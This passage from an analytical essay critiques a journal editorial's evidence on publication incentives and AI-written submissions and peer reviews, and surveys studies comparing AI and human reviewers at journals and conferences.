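- Yₛₜ is the number of papers that school *s* submitted in month *t*.
- αₛ is a fixed effect for the school, which accounts for some schools always submitting more than others.
- γₜ is a fixed effect for the month, which accounts for changes that affect all schools equally, such as a rise in the journal's reputation.
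- Responderₛ × PostChatGPTₜ equals 1 for Responders from November 2022 onwards and 0 otherwise.
- β is the extra change at Responders, the number the editors want to know.
- εₛₜ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

If Responders went from 0.4 to 0.7 submissions a month and their partners went from 0.3 to 0.5, β would be 0.1, because Responders gained 0.3 and their partners gained 0.2. This method, called difference-in-differences, uses the partners' change to estimate how much submissions from Responders would have changed if Responders had been no more responsive to the ranking than their partners.

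### What the editors found

The table gives the editors' estimates of β, in submissions per school per month, with standard errors in brackets.

| Submissions | All 96 schools | Without mainland China and Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.101 (0.040) | 0.067 (0.036) |
| 0–15% | −0.005 (0.029) | −0.009 (0.027) |
| 15–30% | 0.060 (0.016) | 0.048 (0.015) |
| 30–70% | 0.032 (0.010) | 0.024 (0.009) |
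| Above 70% | 0.014 (0.008) | 0.007 (0.006) |

An extra 0.101 submissions a month is about 1.2 papers a year for each of the 48 Responder schools, or about 58 a year in total. The range within two standard errors is a quarter of a paper to 2.2 papers a year per school. All of the increase came from papers with AI scores of 15% or higher.

Fifty-eight papers a year is nearly five a month, or about 15% of the journal's rise of 33 a month since ChatGPT's release. The true share could be smaller, because a paper with authors at two Responders may count twice. The figure also doesn't measure the whole effect of incentives, because it captures only the difference between the groups, and non-Responders may reward publications too.

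The editors ran the second version without schools in mainland China and Hong Kong because the number of researchers there has grown especially fast. Judging from the number of monthly records, this removes only four schools, yet the estimate falls by a third, to 0.8 papers a year per Responder, which is less than two standard errors from zero. The editors correctly describe the results as "directionally similar", but a result that depends this much on four schools is fragile. Still, the drop is not clear evidence against incentives, because some Chinese universities have paid very large rewards for publication.

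### Whether incentives produced weak papers

The editors use the comparison to explain the rise in "low-quality AI-augmented submissions". But about 60% of the extra papers from Responders were in the noisy 15–30% band, where papers did no worse with editors than those with little AI writing. Heavily AI-written papers made up only 14% of the increase, and the estimate for them is less than two standard errors from zero in both versions.

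If the extra papers did as well as other papers in their bands, editors desk-rejected about 49% of them and invited 9% for revision, compared with 48% and 10% of all submissions since ChatGPT's release. By this rough estimate, the extra papers were about as good as the journal's usual submissions. The editors could check this directly, since they know which schools the papers came from, but they do not publish outcomes for Responders.

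The results therefore more strongly support the claim that incentives led to more papers than the claim that they led to worse ones. More papers of ordinary quality still add to the work of editors and reviewers. Gartenberg and colleagues also write that "heavy reliance on AI writing" in particular seems to be a response to incentives, but their evidence is weakest for the papers with the most AI writing.

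### Whether growth in publications measures incentives

A school can publish more for reasons unrelated to its rewards, such as hiring more researchers, and the UTD ranking does not adjust for faculty size. Pirkul told Mahajan-Bansal that his team tried to adjust for it in the first year but gave up because many schools did not respond and others sent incorrect data. The list also changed. UT Dallas has data for *Manufacturing and Service Operations Management* only from 1999, so schools strong in that field would show some growth after 2004 even if their researchers had worked at the same pace.

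The editors' essay describes Responders as schools whose submissions to UTD-list journals increased, but the article identifies them by increased publications, which also depend on journals' decisions. A school could become a Responder without submitting more papers if its researchers wrote better ones.

A school can also have strong incentives and little growth. Michigan State's business school fell from 15th to 47th in the UTD ranking between 2005 and 2020, according to Broad College (2026). It already had a list of "Highly Regarded Journals" in those years, and from 2014 it measured research success mainly by the share of publications in those journals. It then replaced the list, partly to compete better in the UTD and *Financial Times* rankings. A school like this could easily be a non-Responder, yet Gartenberg and colleagues describe that group as schools without "counting" incentives.

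Incentives can also change after the classification ends. The University of Houston's business school made publishing more top-journal articles a key objective for 2020–2025, and Bauer College (2022) reported rising from 69th to 35th among US schools in a single year.

If such errors were random, they would shrink the estimate, so the real effect of incentives could be larger than 0.101. Systematic differences between the groups are a more serious problem because they could produce the result even if incentives had no effect.

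Size is one such difference. Responders published more than their partners after 2005, so they probably also submitted more papers before ChatGPT's release. Scored submissions to the journal later rose by 38%. If both groups grew at that rate, and each Responder had previously submitted about three more papers a year than its partner, Responders' submissions would have risen by the full 0.101 a month more than their partners', even if researchers in both groups responded to AI in the same way. School fixed effects remove the gap in starting levels but not the larger absolute gain that comes with a higher starting level.

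The AI-use bands do not fit this explanation well. If the growth had followed the journal's usual mix, about 0.09 of the 0.101 would have been above the 30% line, but the editors found only 0.046. This is also a problem for the editors, because growth at Responders involved less heavy AI use than growth at the journal as a whole. Comparing percentage growth, or the share of each school's papers in each band, would have accounted for size.

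Responders might well have kept growing faster than their partners after 2022 even without AI, as they had for 15 years. The regression gives one average difference between the periods before and after ChatGPT's release, so it cannot show whether the gap was already widening in 2021 and 2022.

Language and career stage are other possible explanations. *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) estimated AI writing in more than two million biomedical articles from 2021 to 2024. AI writing increased more in countries with lower English proficiency and at lower-ranked institutions. It also increased more among corresponding authors, who usually oversee a paper, if they were earlier in their careers or had published less. If fast-growing business schools have more researchers of these kinds, they would show more AI writing whatever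 their tenure rules. Excluding mainland China and Hong Kong removes only part of this difference.

Liu and colleagues also found some support for the editors' view. First authors who had published more papers in the current and previous year showed larger increases in AI writing, especially in non-English-speaking countries. The difference was small among corresponding authors. Liu and colleagues caution that publishing often is not the same as being under pressure to publish.

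Gartenberg and colleagues call their measure of incentives "noisy" and ask for more rigorous work. The essay also acknowledges that the analysis "is not perfect", but concludes, "No surprise: incentives matter." The comparison makes this conclusion plausible but does not establish it.

Researchers could test more directly whether publication incentives drive AI use by collecting schools' incentive policies and sorting the schools by what they actually reward. Baruch, El Paso, Bowling Green and others have put their policies online, although the editors write that institutions do not publicly announce them. Schools that introduced or abolished a bonus after 2022 would be especially useful, because researchers could compare each school's submissions before and after the change.

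### Other evidence on incentives and quality

Research from before ChatGPT is better evidence that rewards influence what academics submit. Garfinkel, Hammoudeh and Weston (2024) found in *Academic publishing behavior and pay across business fields* that finance departments reward articles outside the top three finance journals much less than other business departments reward articles in a broader set of journals. Their survey suggests that these differences affect where academics send their work.

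The effect of publication incentives on quality may depend on the type of reward. *Are Cash Bonuses the Right Incentive for Science Authors* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2011) summarized a study by Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan of submissions to the journal *Science* from 2000 to 2009. Cash bonuses were associated with 46% more submissions, and tying a department's funding to publications with 24% more, but neither was associated with more publications. Career incentives such as tenure, promotion and higher salaries were associated with only 12% more submissions but 34% more publications.

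That pattern suggests cash bonuses encourage authors to submit papers with little chance of success, while career rewards may encourage them to write better ones. The evidence comes from one very selective journal, and a reader objected in the comments that bonuses may only reflect wider pressure on researchers or differences between national cultures. If the pattern also holds for business schools, the editors' comparison combines two incentives with quite different effects, because either could make a school a Responder.

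## How AI-written reviews differ from human ones

Reviewers at *Organization Science* have also started writing with AI. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that the strain on volunteers may partly explain this. Their figures offer little support for this explanation, since the average number of reviews per reviewer stayed about the same and the number of papers sent to reviewers rose by only about a tenth. Reviewers may still be busier overall, because other journals also send them requests.

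### How AI use in reviews grew

By early 2026, over 30% of the reviews entered as text had an AI score of 15% or higher. Before ChatGPT, the share was close to zero, according to Cohen in *AI is flooding peer review*. The 30–70% band grew fastest, and the editors write that their own experiments link such scores to substantial use of AI in the writing. The newsletter Scalene (2026) quotes an essay, published three days after the editorial, in which the editors gave the overall share as "nearly 40%". The editors don't explain the difference, and in their next essay they again gave the share as over 30%.

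These figures leave out the 21% of reviews that reviewers uploaded as PDFs. If 30% of the text reviews contain AI writing, the share for all reviews is between about 24% (if none of the PDFs do) and 45% (if all of them do). The true figure is probably much closer to 30% than to either extreme, but the editors could narrow the range by scoring a few hundred PDFs by hand, as they did with manuscripts.

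The study does not report the number of reviews in each band, so readers cannot calculate an error rate as they can for abstracts. If human reviews score above 15% as often as human abstracts did, about one in 20, then three or four percentage points of the 30% are false positives. The error rate may well be lower for reviews, because they give the detector more text than abstracts do.

The average review has about 1,120 words, enough for roughly three of Pangram's windows, so a middling score can come from a report that a human and a chatbot wrote in separate parts. Economist Joshua Gans describes such a case in *What to do about AI referee reports*. Pangram classed two reviews of his work as entirely AI-generated. In another, the reviewer had apparently written the opening description of the paper and left the comments to AI. Gans notes that detectors also flag reports in which reviewers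 took their own notes and had AI write them up, and he sees nothing wrong with unpaid reviewers doing so.

Heavily AI-written reviews are still rare. Gartenberg and colleagues count 188 in their appendix, less than 2% of the 10,389 reviews. Judging from a regression table there, the average AI score of a paper's reviews was about 0.08 over the whole period, and the highest-scoring review of each paper averaged only about 0.14.

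The same table relates the AI score of a paper to the AI scores of its reviews. A fully AI-written abstract is associated with reviews whose AI scores are 0.176 higher on average, but most of this difference reflects timing, since authors and reviewers took up AI in the same years. Among papers from the same quarter with the same editors, the difference is 0.032 (standard error 0.014). The remaining difference may arise because reviewers put less effort into papers they find weak, or because authors and reviewers in some subfields both use AI more. Reviewers also quote the papers they assess, so AI-written sentences from a manuscript could slightly raise a review's AI score.

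The University of Oregon warns of automated reviews of automated papers. This combination appears to be only slightly more common than expected by chance, with a difference of 0.03.

### Comparing reviews of the same paper

The editors used their strongest design to test whether AI changes what reviewers write about. They compared reviews of the same manuscript and adjusted for each reviewer's habits. Reviews of one paper usually arrive within weeks of each other, so this comparison also removes most of the effect of changes over time.

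If a reviewer usually gives theory five percentage points more attention than the other reviewers of the same papers do, but gives it 11 points more in a review she writes with AI, the regression attributes the additional six points to her use of AI. A review can contribute only if the journal has another text review of that paper and another review by that person. The topic comparison covers 7,208 of the 10,389 reviews.

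The editors measured a review's attention to five topics by counting words from a list for each one. They then calculated each topic's share of the listed words in the review, so that longer reviews wouldn't score higher on every topic. The table shows the predicted difference, in standard deviations, between a review with an AI score of 1 and one with a score of 0.

| Topic | Examples of listed words | Difference (SD) | Standard error |
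|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | mechanism, framework, hypothesis, boundary condition | +0.251 | 0.106 |
| Contribution | novel, gap, implications, extend | +0.127 | 0.116 |
| Clarity | unclear, well-written, structure, typo | −0.016 | 0.104 |
| Data | sample, survey, interview, validity | −0.279 | 0.109 |
| Empirics | regression, endogeneity, fixed effects, robustness | −0.102 | 0.108 |

Only the results for theory and data are statistically significant, and neither by much. Testing five topics makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear by chance. A common correction for this requires an estimate to be about 2.6 times its standard error. The estimate for data falls just short of that, and the one for theory is 2.4 times its standard error. The two results also aren't independent, because the shares add up to 100%, so more attention to theory means less to something else.

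The differences are also modest. If topic shares follow a bell curve, a fully AI-written version of a typical review would move from the middle of the range for data to about the 39th percentile. The predicted change is half as large for a review with an AI score of 0.5. In a simpler appendix comparison without fixed effects, theory's share of the listed words was 5.7 percentage points higher in reviews with AI scores above 70% than in those below 30%, and data's share was 6.0 points lower.

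The table's estimates for empirics, clarity and contribution could each easily be zero. Empirics is the topic closest to methods, and the editors classify clarity and contribution as presentation. Descriptions of the results have sometimes gone further than the table supports. The later essay from Organization Science refers to a focus on theory "over data and methods", and Murray told the University of Oregon that AI reviews concentrate on theoretical framing and presentation.

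The same design gives a much clearer result for readability. A fully AI-written review scores 2.388 SD lower on Flesch Reading Ease than a human one, with a standard error of 0.111. This figure is not comparable with the difference the editors found between abstracts by the same author, which was less than half as large in SD. Averages over a 1,120-word review vary less from text to text than averages over a 250-word abstract, so one SD probably represents fewer Flesch points for reviews. AI-written reviews also contain more jargon and nominalizations.

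The editors expect such reviews to make more work for the editors and authors interpreting them. That is plausible, but they did not ask either group. AI does not seem to have made reviews much longer or shorter. The estimate for a fully AI-written review is 27 extra words, with a standard error of 48.

One source of bias can remain even with both sets of fixed effects. Editors often choose reviewers with different expertise for a paper, and the same reviewer may know one paper's methods well and another's hardly at all. If reviewers use a chatbot mainly when they feel unqualified to assess the data, they would have written less about the data on those papers even without the chatbot.

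### What the word counts miss

Counting words is easy and anyone can repeat it, but it measures vocabulary, and a reviewer can make a point without using the listed terms. "You only talked to managers who stayed" is a serious criticism of a study's data but contains no word from the data list. The counts also don't distinguish praise from criticism. "The sample is excellent" and "the sample is useless" each add one to the data count.

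Some listed words have other meanings common in this field. The clarity list includes "organization" and "structure", which reviewers for a journal about organizations presumably often use to describe the companies in a study. The empirics list includes "did", as an abbreviation of difference-in-differences. Unless the program is case-sensitive, it would count "the authors did not explain" as a comment on statistics. Errors like these make real differences harder to detect, so the lack of a clear result for clarity and empirics is weak evidence that AI use doesn't change how much reviews discuss those topics.

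A more serious problem is that AI may change the words of a review without changing its points. A reviewer might write "why would bonuses make people leave?" A chatbot could turn this into "the theoretical mechanism linking bonuses to turnover requires further development", which adds two theory words to the same question. The fixed effects cannot separate this rewording from a real shift in reviewers' attention, because the rewording happens only in the reports that use AI.

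The editors could test for the effect of rewording by telling a chatbot to rewrite human reviews from before ChatGPT while keeping every point, then counting the listed words in both versions. If theory's share rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, rewording alone could explain the result.

### Whether AI-written reviews cover a narrower range

The editors also claim that AI-written reviews are "much narrower than human ones." Their evidence is a chart they made with principal component analysis, which reduces each review's five topic shares to two dimensions. The horizontal axis is the combination of shares on which reviews differ most, and the vertical axis is the next most important combination.

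In this chart, the horizontal axis runs from data and empirics to theory and captures 33.0% of the variation. The vertical axis runs from theory and data to clarity and contribution and captures 27.6%. The chart therefore leaves out almost 40% of the variation.

The editors drew one ellipse around 95% of the heavily AI-written reviews and another around 95% of the reviews since ChatGPT's release with no detected AI writing. The ellipse for AI-written reviews is smaller. To check that this was not due to the larger number of human reviews, they repeated the comparison with equal numbers and got a similar result. Each group has 188 reviews in the appendix, but the random sample of human reviews is listed as 118 in the article. The 118 remains in the final version and may be a misprint.

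Matching the sample sizes addresses a minor concern, because a larger sample makes such an ellipse more precise but not systematically wider. The number of listed words in each review could matter more. If a reviewer's natural emphasis on data is 20%, chance alone would typically move the measured share by about 13 percentage points in a short report with ten listed words, and by about six points in a report with 40. If very short reports are mostly human, or if AI uses more listed words per page, human reviews will look more varied even when reviewers' interests are equally varied in both groups.

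The chart also compares reviews of different papers by different people, without the fixed effects that make the topic comparison convincing. Heavily AI-written reviews probably come mostly from the last two years, and if the papers from those years were more alike, their reviews would be too.

If the difference is real, "narrower" means that AI-written reviews resemble one another more in their mix of topics, which makes their ellipse smaller. Each may still cover as many topics as a human review, or more, because a review that mixes the topics in average proportions lies near the middle of the chart, while one that discusses only data lies near the edge. The similarity would be a loss for the editor, who may learn more from a theorist and a statistician than from two balanced reports.

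Research using another method supports the idea that AI makes reviews more alike. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) converted 75,800 reviews from the ICLR conference into embeddings and measured how similar reviews of different papers were. The average similarity was 0.486 among fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 among the others. The gap was larger in the sections on weaknesses and questions, but it is still small. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a random pair of AI-generated reviews would be more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time. Embeddings avoid the problems of word lists, but the similarity they measure may partly reflect a shared writing style.

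Gartenberg and colleagues contrast their finding with earlier research that found a strong overlap between AI and human reviews. Comparing topic shares cannot resolve this disagreement, because two reviews can give each topic the same share of attention and raise entirely different objections. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared individual criticisms. It found that humans had also raised 74% of the points made by purpose-built AI reviewers, but a single AI reviewer raised only 27% of the humans' points.

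### Effects on editors' decisions

If AI-written reviews are worse, they might lead editors to worse decisions. Using 3,470 papers that had passed desk review, the editors tested whether papers were more likely to be rejected when their reviews scored higher, on average, for AI writing. The coefficient is 0.033, with a standard error of 0.061. Adding fixed effects for editors raises it to at most 0.046, and the editors report similar results when they instead test whether a paper had at least one heavily AI-written review.

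The test does not rule out a moderate effect on the risk of rejection. Two standard errors either side of the estimate of 0.033 give a range from −0.09 to 0.16 for a paper whose reviews are all fully AI-written, compared with one whose reviews are all human. For a paper with one fully AI-written review out of three, the risk of rejection would be between three percentage points lower and five points higher. Missing PDFs make each paper's average less accurate, which probably pushes the estimate towards zero.

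The editors think it "very likely" that their colleagues ignore AI-written reviews and rely on human reviewers or their own judgment, and in their later essay for Organization Science they state this as fact. Cohen quotes Gartenberg as explaining that editors do not know which reviews are AI-written, but read them and find that "they're not informing the editor's ultimate recommendation."

Thiel takes the same result as evidence that AI-assisted reviews do not systematically distort outcomes. She assumes that reviewers who submit such reports stand behind them. She argues that if uncontrolled and undisclosed AI use is already neutral, a transparent system trained for the journal might do considerably better. She also thinks the realistic alternative to an AI review is often one by a tired human with too little time.

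Neither conclusion follows from the regression, which measures only whether AI-written reviews change the overall rejection rate. If AI-written reviews recommend rejection as often as human ones do, the coefficient would be about zero even if editors followed every one of them. That would be the likely result if reviewers reach their own verdicts and use AI only to write them up, as Gans describes.

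Thiel's reading has a similar weakness. If AI-written reviews led editors to reject ten good papers and keep ten weak ones, the rejection rate would not change, but 20 decisions would be wrong. A review that editors ignore would not change the rate either, but it would still leave the author without a useful report. The editors add that AI-written reviews could weaken papers when authors revise in response to them, but they publish no evidence on revisions.

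Reviewers' recommendations would help decide between the two readings. The journal collects one with every report, so when an AI-written review and a human review of the same paper disagreed, the editors could count how often the decision matched each recommendation. If their colleagues discount AI-written reviews, they should side with the human reviewer well over half the time. Cohen reports a similar finding, that human reviews correlated with decisions and AI-heavy ones did not, but it appears in neither the article nor its appendix.

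The recommendations would also show whether AI-written reviews are more lenient. One of the AI-generated reviews Gans received was the most positive of the set. If that is typical and rejection rates have not fallen, editors are probably discounting the praise.

Testing Thiel's claim requires a measure of whether the decisions were right. The journal could give a sample of papers to new reviewers who agree not to use AI and are not told the original outcome. It could then check whether their verdicts match decisions based on AI-written reviews as often as they match decisions based on human ones. With only 188 heavily AI-written reviews, *Organization Science* would probably have to pool its records with other journals to get a precise answer.

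## Experiments comparing AI and human reviews

The editors of *Organization Science* concluded that AI reviews are not equal to human ones because the AI reviews were harder to read, less concerned with data and more similar to one another. But six months later, Harvard researchers King and Worthington (2026) reported in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews were better than those of well-paid experts on every measure the pair could construct.

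### Claude against paid experts

The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service that Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science runs for academics who want comments on a draft before they submit it to a journal. Specialists choose a reviewer from another institution, who is paid well to read the whole anonymized paper and write at least a page and a half on how to improve it. King and Worthington used every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, a total of 124 papers and 134 reviews, with two reviews for ten of the papers. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high. The AI was therefore compared with much stronger reviewers than the average unpaid volunteer.

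Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice at its highest reasoning setting. For the "matched" review, it received the same instructions as the human reviewers and had no tools. For the "tuned" review, it received a custom prompt and could search the web, which it did an average of 12.4 times per review. King and Worthington wrote the custom prompt before any judging and did not adjust it to improve the scores.

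The main judge was another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It compared the two reviews of each paper overall and in up to seven areas, such as theory, methods and sources. A judge may favour whichever text comes first, so King and Worthington ran every comparison in both orders. They counted a win only if the same review won both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

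The tuned AI review won 132 of the 134 pairs. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that in the other two, GPT-5.5 changed its choice when the order of the reviews changed. (One of the paper's figures appears to show 134 wins instead.) The result was almost the same when GPT-5.5 could also read the manuscript.

Three former editors of leading journals also judged ten randomly selected pairs of reviews. According to Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, they did not know that an AI model had written one review in each pair, and they chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher 87% to 100% of the time, overall and in every area. The 87% is probably the human editors' figure, since 26 of 30 is 87%.

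The editors' judgments are useful because they do not depend on one AI model's preference for another's writing. But if all three editors read the same ten pairs, as Dolan's account suggests, their 30 judgments provide less evidence than 30 independent ones would. If they are counted as only ten observations, they are consistent with a true preference in anywhere from a little over half of pairs to nearly all of them.

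The editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could not tell whether a confident criticism was correct. King and Worthington checked this separately by comparing claims in the reviews with the manuscripts, counting a claim as wrong if the manuscript contained evidence against it. EconoTimes reports that 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%) of claims in the matched AI reviews found the claim incorrect, compared with 152 of 956 (15.9%) for the human reviews. The AI reviews cited no fabricated sources.

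If the checking was accurate, this is stronger evidence than the rankings because it does not depend on which review a judge preferred. However, it doesn't measure how important each remark is. A reviewer who misreads a table but notices that the main comparison is invalid has helped the author more than one who makes ten correct remarks about labels.

### Objections to the Harvard comparison

Hendrik Erz, a researcher in computational social science, thinks a win rate of almost 100% should arouse suspicion because social scientists usually find much weaker effects. But a win rate measures how often one review is judged better, not by how much, so a consistent judge could pick the AI reviews every time even if each was only slightly more thorough.

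The near-perfect score could also mean that GPT-5.5 was responding to a superficial feature that all the AI reviews shared. King and Worthington tested two such features, length and style. According to Turner, the AI reviews kept their advantage over human reviews of similar length and over human reviews rewritten in the AI's style.

In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) also collects objections from other readers, including Per Engzell and Lauren Donohue. They point out that the sample contained little qualitative research, that an AI model generated the areas of comparison, and that the former editors may not have specialized in the papers' topics.

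King and Worthington say their sample includes purely qualitative studies, but a handful would be too few to show how AI reviews compare on studies that use interviews or ethnography. The objection about the areas probably matters more for the rankings by area than for the overall ranking. The lack of specialists is more serious, because an editor from another field can recognize a clear and thorough review but may not notice that it lacks an objection a specialist would consider decisive.

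Hindsight may also have favored the AI reviews. A model trained years after a human reviewed a draft in 2019 may have been trained on later research that the reviewer could not have known, and perhaps even on the published version of the paper. King and Worthington acknowledge this advantage and test for it. Their main result also limits how much hindsight can explain, because the tuned AI reviews won almost every pair, including those on recent papers, where hindsight is of little use.

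Erz believes that AI models are excellent at reviewing, and he runs his own drafts through one before showing them to colleagues. He mainly objects to the implication that humans could therefore stop reviewing. King and Worthington issued a revised version of their paper the day after his post. It gives the robustness checks their own section and adds a discussion of remaining threats to the conclusions. They do not present the revision as a reply to Erz.

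The two also disclosed a conflict of interest: they helped create and run rapidPeer. They say the findings do not favour the service, which is reasonable because its product did worse in the comparison.

### Two medical journals

Other researchers compared AI and human reviews of the same journal articles and got conflicting results. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok studied 119 articles from the medical journal *BMJ Open*. According to King and Worthington's summary, the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied substantive points than ChatGPT did. Rajakumar and colleagues conclude that AI can screen papers for basic errors but lacks insight and critical judgment.

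A smaller comparison at a cardiology journal favoured AI. Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, used 40 manuscripts, half of which the journal had accepted, and 77 human reviews. They generated 41 more reviews with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Two investigators rewrote all 118 reviews in a common format to remove signs of AI, and two editors then scored them without knowing who or what had written each one.

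The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. Zancanaro and colleagues report that AI did significantly better on five of seven criteria, including balance, precision and suggestions for improvement, but their table shows that it did so on six. They leave comprehension of the manuscript (P = 0.031) out of their count but include clarity of the recommendation, where the evidence is slightly weaker (P = 0.043).

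They also compared the reviewers' recommendations with the journal's final decisions. The AI recommendation matched the decision for 27 of 40 papers (67.5%), and the majority of human reviewers matched it for 23 of 32 (71.9%). Zancanaro and colleagues call AI "non-inferior", but the sample is too small to support that claim. Within two standard errors of the observed difference, the AI's match rate could be anywhere from 26 percentage points lower than the humans' to 17 points higher.

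The comparison also favours the human reviewers in two ways. The journal's editors had presumably read the human reviews before deciding, so those reviews could have influenced the decisions they are supposed to predict. The human figure leaves out eight papers on which the reviewers were evenly split, and these were probably hard cases. A fairer test might show AI doing better, but it would need many more papers.

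Agreement with a journal's decision is a questionable measure of a review's quality. Matsubara (2026), in a letter also titled *AI as a peer reviewer*, replies that acceptance depends on timing, journal policy and fit as well as scientific value. A low-ranked journal rejected one of his papers, and a top-ranked one then accepted it with only minor formatting changes. The cardiology sample supports his point, because all 20 rejected manuscripts were eventually published. An AI reviewer that recommended publishing one of them may have made a better judgment than the journal.

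### The trial at an AI conference

AAAI-26, a major AI conference, tested AI reviews on a far larger scale in late 2025. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the organizers gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and they did not replace any human reviewers.

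Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the system used OpenAI's GPT-5. It examined each paper in five stages, covering the story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier research. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. The organizers produced all the reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper.

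Authors, reviewers and senior committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, each rating one review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews got better average ratings than human reviews on six of nine criteria. Their lead was 0.67 points for identifying technical errors, 0.61 for raising points the respondent had not considered and 0.48 for thoroughness. On the other three criteria, respondents thought AI reviews overemphasized minor issues more, made more technical errors of their own and gave slightly more unhelpful suggestions. The most common complaint in written comments was poor judgment of a paper's novelty and importance.

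Respondents knew which reviews came from AI and chose whether to take part. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. An author may resent a human reviewer who recommended rejection, whereas the AI reviews made no recommendation. Biswas and colleagues found that authors favoured AI by larger margins than committee members did, so the size of AI's overall lead depends partly on who answered.

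The committee's answers suggest that AI and human reviewers notice different things. About 47% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper, though that could still affect many decisions at a conference of this size.

### Feedback sent to authors

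None of these comparisons tracked what authors did with the comments. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, came closer with a randomized experiment on 31,020 preprints from the first half of 2024. For about half of the papers, they emailed the authors a link to AI feedback on their work, and they sent nothing for the rest.

Over the next month, papers in the feedback group had 0.005 more revisions on average, or roughly one extra revision for every 200 papers that received feedback. This small difference is a 12.55% increase because few authors revise a preprint in any given month. The figures imply about 0.04 revisions per paper without feedback. Many authors probably never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the comments may have been larger.

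The increase was about 20% for papers whose authors all worked outside English-speaking countries, and close to zero for the rest. It was also clear for papers by less-cited and earlier-career authors. Wang and colleagues suggest that AI feedback helps researchers most when they have little access to criticism from colleagues. This is plausible, but revising a paper does not necessarily improve it.

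The control group received no email, so some authors in the feedback group may have revised simply because a message reminded them of their paper. Wang and colleagues compared the old and new versions and found slightly more substantive changes in the feedback group, which suggests that authors responded to the comments. They also found that, among authors who had used little AI before the experiment, those who received feedback used somewhat more of it in later papers. The average estimated share of AI text in those papers was 15.0%, compared with 14.2% in the control group.

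### Why the results differ

King and Worthington's results conflict with the *Organization Science* study partly because the AI reviews were produced differently. The journal's reviewers decided when to use a chatbot, which one to use and how much of the review to leave to it. King and Worthington gave one of the best models available the full paper and detailed instructions every time. Their results show what AI can do under good conditions, while the journal's records cover the reviews that editors actually receive.

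Careful design helps AI reviewers find many more errors. Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in published papers, and their system caught 64% of them, while a single prompt asking for a review caught 43%. The gap was widest for flaws in a paper's story, such as how it frames its problem, of which the system caught 67% and the single prompt 35%. One AI model created the errors and another judged whether each review had caught them, so the percentages may not carry over to real mistakes, but the comparison between the two methods is fair.

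The models also differed in age. The *Organization Science* reviews date from February 2026 or earlier, and the *BMJ Open* comparison probably also used a model older than Claude Opus 4.8. Verma, an information scientist, had six OpenAI models review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 language technology conference. Four recommended accepting nearly all of them, while two newer models, o3 and GPT-5, recommended accepting about two-thirds. Verma contrasts these rates with the conference's acceptance rate of less than 25%, but the comparison holds only if the 137 manuscripts are typical of its submissions, and he gave the models no target rate. Even so, the difference between models is large enough to change the result of a study that relies on AI recommendations.

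Newer models do not win every comparison as easily as Claude did at Harvard. The web page of *CMU Paper Reviewer*, an AI reviewing tool, describes a test in which scientists judged each point in a set of reviews. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. This test was harder in one respect, because the AI had to equal the best of a paper's reviewers. The result may have been closer because human experts judged each criticism.

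The studies also measured different things. The *Organization Science* editors measured readability and choice of topics, but not whether the reviewers' points were correct. King and Worthington measured accuracy and asked judges which review was better. Both sets of measurements may be right, because a review could use long words, seldom mention data and still identify more real problems than a human-written one.

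Comparing reviews one pair at a time also cannot show whether AI reviews are too alike. Even if an AI review of each paper were better than either of two human reviews, an editor who replaced both humans with AI might get the same objections twice and lose a point that only one of the humans would have raised. King and Worthington say they did not measure the collective consequences of switching to AI reviewers, which would include this loss of variety.

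Their results also concern only one of the two jobs of peer review, which is helping authors improve a draft. The other is helping a journal decide what to publish, and RapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal. Turner argues that AI may already be able to take over the first job, but that an accountable person should still decide what a journal publishes. The complaints at AAAI-26 about AI's judgment of novelty and importance partly support this division, since editors rely on such judgments when they choose between sound papers.

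None of these experiments tests what happens when human reviewers choose to use AI, as some do at *Organization Science*. The organizers of NeurIPS (2026) designed a trial that does. For each paper, they randomly give a participating reviewer no help, access to an AI model with minimal guidance, or access with more structured guidance. Because access is assigned at random, busy or less qualified reviewers should be equally common in all three groups, so the organizers can separate the effect of offering AI from the habits of the people who choose it.

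## Submissions and AI writing in other fields

The editors of *Organization Science* think their journal is typical, because editors in other disciplines told them of similar changes. Few journals publish submission figures that could confirm this. Researchers have instead studied preprints, economics working papers, conference submissions and doctoral dissertations, and have found AI writing in all four groups. They disagree about whether AI also increased the number of papers.

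### Authors who started using AI

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, estimated how much more researchers produce once they write with AI. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). To detect AI writing, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the originals and in the rewrites. They counted researchers as adopters from the month of their first abstract that looked AI-assisted by this measure. They compared adopters' output before and after that month with the output of similar researchers who had no such abstract.

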